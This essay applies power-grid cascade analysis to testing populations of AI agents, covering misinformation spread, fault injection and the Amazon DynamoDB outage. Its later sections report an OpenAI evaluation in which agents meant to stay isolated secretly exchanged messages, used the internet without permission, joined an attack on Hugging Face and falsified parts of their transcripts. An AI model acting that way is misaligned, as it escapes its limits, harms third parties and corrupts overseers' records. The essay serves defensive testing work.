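In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some groups with agents assigned to review the work.

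In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false statement that started with the coordinator reached every agent. One that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of the agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) likewise finds that targeting hubs, the agents with the most connections, is the most efficient way to change a convention that a population has adopted. A search could therefore start with the hubs, but it should also cover other agents, since many trigger sets in the Polish grid included lightly loaded branches.

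Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false statement in round t. A message from an agent that relies on the statement persuades the receiver with probability β, and an agent that relies on it stops doing so with probability δ. The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. If β is 0.37, messages from three agents that rely on the statement persuade a receiver 75% of the time when they arrive in the same round.

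While few agents rely on the statement, their number grows if βρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly the network's connections multiply a small disturbance. If six agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 5. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a decentralised group. With those values, βρ is 1.85, or 74 times δ. Stopping the growth without increasing δ would require reducing β from 0.37 to below 0.005.

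This criterion is less useful for a strictly one-way chain. There ρ is zero, so the criterion predicts no growth, but the statement can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the last. Xie and colleagues observed this stepwise spread in the chain frameworks they tested.

The figures also depend on how the statement is presented. In LangChain, one of the chain frameworks, a bare false claim sent as an ordinary message corrupted the final result in at most 3.3% of runs. When the claim was presented as something official, such as company policy, it corrupted the result in 85.0% to 96.7% of runs. The tests in which every agent adopted the notice had placed it in an agent's instructions, so those tests are weak evidence of how often an ordinary mistake would spread as far.

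### The five conditions in agent terms

The conditions for a usable warning from a grid search translate fairly directly.

| Condition | Grid | Population of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The event is in the event set | lines, generators, relays | wrong or compromised agents; lost, late or false messages; failed tools and monitors |
| The starting state is right | loads, flows, existing outages | permissions, open channels, waiting work, stored memories, existing faults |
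| The simulator spreads failure realistically | overloads, voltage, relay action | whether agents accept bad input, check it, retry or try something else |
| The search reaches the set | pairs and triples of outages | combinations of faults, each run several times |
| Someone can act on the result | trim trees, reset a relay, shed load | withdraw a permission, stop a run, delay a launch |

The set of failures to test is harder to define for agents than for power lines, which are normally either in service or out. A message can be wrong in too many ways to list, and its wording may matter as much as its content. A tester can begin with broad types of fault. For example, the software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay, drop or shorten a message, slow down a tool, or report that a tool is missing. It also records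 each injected fault alongside the agents' actions, so the tester can trace the consequences.

Outside information also belongs on the list. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one false article at the top of the search results reduced the accuracy of GPT-5, now an older model, from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the model could have searched more and read thousands of truthful sources. If a thousand agents use the same search tool, one article could mislead many of them at once, much as uncut trees disabled three separate lines in Ohio.

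A tester needs to know what each agent can read, change and contact at the start of a run, and how much work is waiting. *DeepStress* (2026) tests search agents in an environment where the documents they find may be untrustworthy, irrelevant or false. A tester who starts every run with reliable tools and no backlog would repeat the mistake FirstEnergy made in its summer study, when it assumed that all transmission equipment was in service.

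A simple simulator is most likely to go wrong in how it models agents' responses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a human colleague might question a dubious result, while an agent typically accepts it and builds on it. But agents can also retry, ask for help or look for another way to finish the task. A simulator that gives every agent the same fixed chance of accepting an error, as the formula above does, leaves all of this out.

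### Counting the cases for 1,000 agents

A hypothetical population of 1,000 agents has 1,000 sets of one agent, 499,500 sets of two and 166,167,000 sets of three, or about 167 million in total. Suppose the agents also rely on 20 supporting services, such as databases, search tools and monitors, each of which may be working or silently degraded. The services then have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and pairing each state with each set of agents gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cases.

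At one second per case, a computer would need about five years to test the sets of agents alone and 5.5 million years to test the full list. Running language models also costs much more than calculating power flows. If one run of the whole population cost a dollar (a tenth of a cent per agent), testing each of the 167 million sets once would cost $167 million.

A tester can shorten the list a lot. Allowing at most two degraded services reduces the services' possible states from over a million to 211, and the total number of cases to about 35 billion. Many agents may also be copies of one another. If the 1,000 agents fill only ten roles, and all agents in a role are interchangeable, there are 285 different sets of up to three agents. Combined with the 211 states of the services, that makes 60,135 cases, which a large company could run.

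The saving disappears if agents in the same role have different permissions, memories or contacts. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* points out that the position of an attacker's agents makes no difference in a fully mixed population, because every position is equivalent. Their position does matter in a network with hubs.

Because results vary randomly between runs, a tester has to try each set of faults several times. Suppose a set of faults starts a widespread failure in 30% of runs. A tester who tries it once will probably miss the failure, and needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some runs will fail without any injected fault, so the tester also needs runs without injected faults for comparison.

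The Random Chemistry search used on the Polish grid might again reduce the number of cases to test. But it relies on a dangerous set of failures staying dangerous when more failures are added, which may often be false for agents. For example, two garbled messages that look plausible might go unnoticed, but eighty could easily set off an alarm and stop the run.

### Where agents differ from power lines

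Power flow obeys the same physical equations in every grid, and a line's impedance is known before anyone switches it on. Researchers know of no such equations for agents. Xie and colleagues had to fit β separately for each arrangement, and it ranged from 0.37 in a decentralised group to 0.92 in a chain. Their formula matched the observed spread closely, which shows that it can describe a group somebody has already measured, but it may fail for a new one.

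Agents may also fail together. If three agents check a result and each independently misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time, all three miss it in one case in a thousand. If they instead run on the same model and always miss the same cases, all three miss it in one case in ten. Components of a grid can also fail from a common cause, but a grid seldom consists almost entirely of copies of one component.

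*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that larger groups of agents are harder to take over, because an attacker has to win a larger share of the agents' attention. That is plausible when the attacker has to persuade each agent separately. Larger groups would offer less protection if one message could persuade every agent that runs on the same AI model.

Agents can also respond to a repair. A utility that trims a tree can expect the power line to stay clear for some years, but agents that lose one way of finishing a task may look for another. A trigger that disappears from the test results after a repair may therefore come back in a different form.

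Agents are much easier to test than power grids in one respect. A company can run its actual agents in a closed test environment, make them fail and start again, whereas nobody can deliberately black out a real grid to see which lines fail. *DoVer* (2025) uses this to check explanations of a failure more directly than any grid simulator can. It keeps everything up to the suspected step, edits that step and lets the agents continue.

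A replay can still mislead, because the agents may behave differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the edit being tested. If a failed run would succeed 30% of the time when repeated unchanged, an edit that does nothing will appear to work in 30% of trials. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore repeats a step many times and compares the range of outcomes. It has confirmed its method on artificial cases with known answers, which is a sensible start but easier than diagnosing a real failure. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines the earlier question of whether the tester has restored the original situation closely enough for a comparison to mean anything. It also describes a useful control from another method, which is to repeat the original action from the restored state as well as trying the changed one.

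### A race between automated processes

Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 is a good check on the comparison because the programs involved acted on one another without human approval and Amazon published a detailed account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The programs were conventional automation, not language-model agents. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

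Other programs find the database by looking up its network address. One program regularly wrote plans listing the servers that address should lead to, and three independent copies of a second program applied them. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the current one.

On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. While it was working, another copy installed a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, then overwrote the newer plan with its own older one. The clean-up deleted the older plan, which left the address pointing to nothing, and the automation could not repair it.

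An N-1 test that switched off one of the three copies would probably have found no problem, since the other two could have kept running. Slowing one copy down caused the outage. To find this failure, a search would have needed delays in its event set and a simulator that tracked the order in which the programs acted.

Engineers restored the address information in about two and a half hours, but customers had problems for another twelve. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost its records of which machines it controlled. It tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that the renewals expired before it could finish. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

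Later that morning, automated health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment sometimes failed these checks, and the system then took it out of service. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic response. The relay on Sammis-Star had similarly disconnected a working line when it registered a heavy load as a short circuit.

Another failure resembled the silent ones in the message experiments. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass a subsystem if that subsystem stopped responding. The subsystem kept responding but returned invalid answers, so the bypass did not work and customers could not open support cases.

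### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were supposed to work separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

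A simulation based on the intended design would have started from the wrong state. With no connections between agents, ρ is zero and one agent's mistake cannot reach another. A search could have tried every combination of faulty agents and found no cascade. MISO made a similar error in 2003, when its model showed a line in service that was out. Here, though, the model would have lacked the connections through which the failure spread.

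Nobody could reasonably have listed the whole sequence beforehand, but one contributing event was easy to foresee: agents would be given tasks that might have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group. A tester could have given a few agents an impossible task and watched what they did, without searching through combinations of failures.

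OpenAI also had warnings. It says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people leading the response did not know that the agents had been communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had found a way to communicate again.

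These accounts have limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and says they were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated also contained passages that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. Unlike power lines, agents can alter the records used to investigate them, so testers need at least one record that the agents cannot change.

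### Requirements for a test

The blackouts suggest six requirements. Researchers have tried parts of some with agents, while others rest mainly on analogy.

| Requirement | What a tester would do | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failed monitors in the event set | disable a monitor, or freeze it at "normal", and add another fault | message and tool faults tried; monitor faults by analogy |
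| Degraded starting states | begin with slow tools, poor information and a backlog | poor search results tried; the combination by analogy |
| Data checked between organisations | compare permissions, time limits and retry settings | by analogy |
| Near misses recorded | keep and examine runs that recovered | recorded in experiments; use in deployment by analogy |
| Limits that act on symptoms | slow or stop activity whatever caused it | related defences tried in small groups |
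| A named owner for each finding | give one person a deadline and the power to stop the run | by analogy, supported by the OpenAI incident |

A frozen monitor is the more important case to test, because a missing one is easier to notice. FirstEnergy's operators had no sign that their alarms had stopped. A simple safeguard is to inject a harmless known fault at regular intervals and check that the alarm reaches a person. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs from five multi-agent systems, covering ten types of fault, for testing whether a monitor can identify what went wrong. These runs are useful for choosing a monitor, but they don't test what happens when the monitor itself fails.

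Backup paths need the same scrutiny. Zhou and colleagues found that agents could recover missing evidence when they had an unaffected path to it, but not when the same fault had affected every path. Similarly, FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it inherited the stalled alarm program.

Organisations can find problems by comparing data that neither would find alone, as with the two relay settings on the German line. Suppose three companies' agents call one another in a chain, and each tries a failed request four times. One request at the start can then lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the failed service at the end. Each company's setting looks reasonable, but together they might overload a recovering service. The companies could find this problem by sharing how many times each one's agents try a request.

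Some test data already include near misses. Zhou and colleagues counted 1,457 runs in which a fault had visible consequences but the agents still completed the task. These runs are worth studying because they show what prevented the failure, and whether it was a deliberate safeguard or luck. The success rate alone would not distinguish them from normal runs.

The equivalent of load shedding for a population of agents is to limit symptoms. A system could cap the number of messages per minute, the number of permissions that agents can change, or the share of agents that may leave their assigned task, even if no one knows what started the trouble. Amazon is adopting limits of this kind. One caps the capacity that a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and another slows incoming work when a queue grows.

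Xie and colleagues tested a related defence that checks claims in messages against claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and asks the sender to rewrite the message. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops any claim that still contradicts the confirmed ones. A middle setting saves money by fully checking only uncertain claims from the most influential agents. The defence prevented the final result from being corrupted in at least 89% of runs. It does not need to know which agent made the first mistake, but it uses a language model to judge some claims, so it might miss the same errors as the agents.

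*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* proposes reducing an agent's influence according to its behaviour. This may work better than making every agent harder to persuade, which makes agreement harder and can give too much weight to a stubborn agent that is wrong.

Testers should include these limits in the simulation, because a defence can cause new problems. Load shedding raised the voltage further in Spain, and Amazon's limit on incoming requests helped its servers recover but left customers with errors for hours. Agents might respond to a message limit by sending longer messages or by retrying as soon as the limit resets.

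Sending a report to the person responsible for a problem doesn't ensure that they act on it. AEP's warning reached FirstEnergy in 2003, and nothing changed. At OpenAI, one team had seen the agents communicating weeks before another team had to decide whether the evaluations could resume. A usable record would include the name of the person who must respond, the deadline, and the runs that must stop until they respond.
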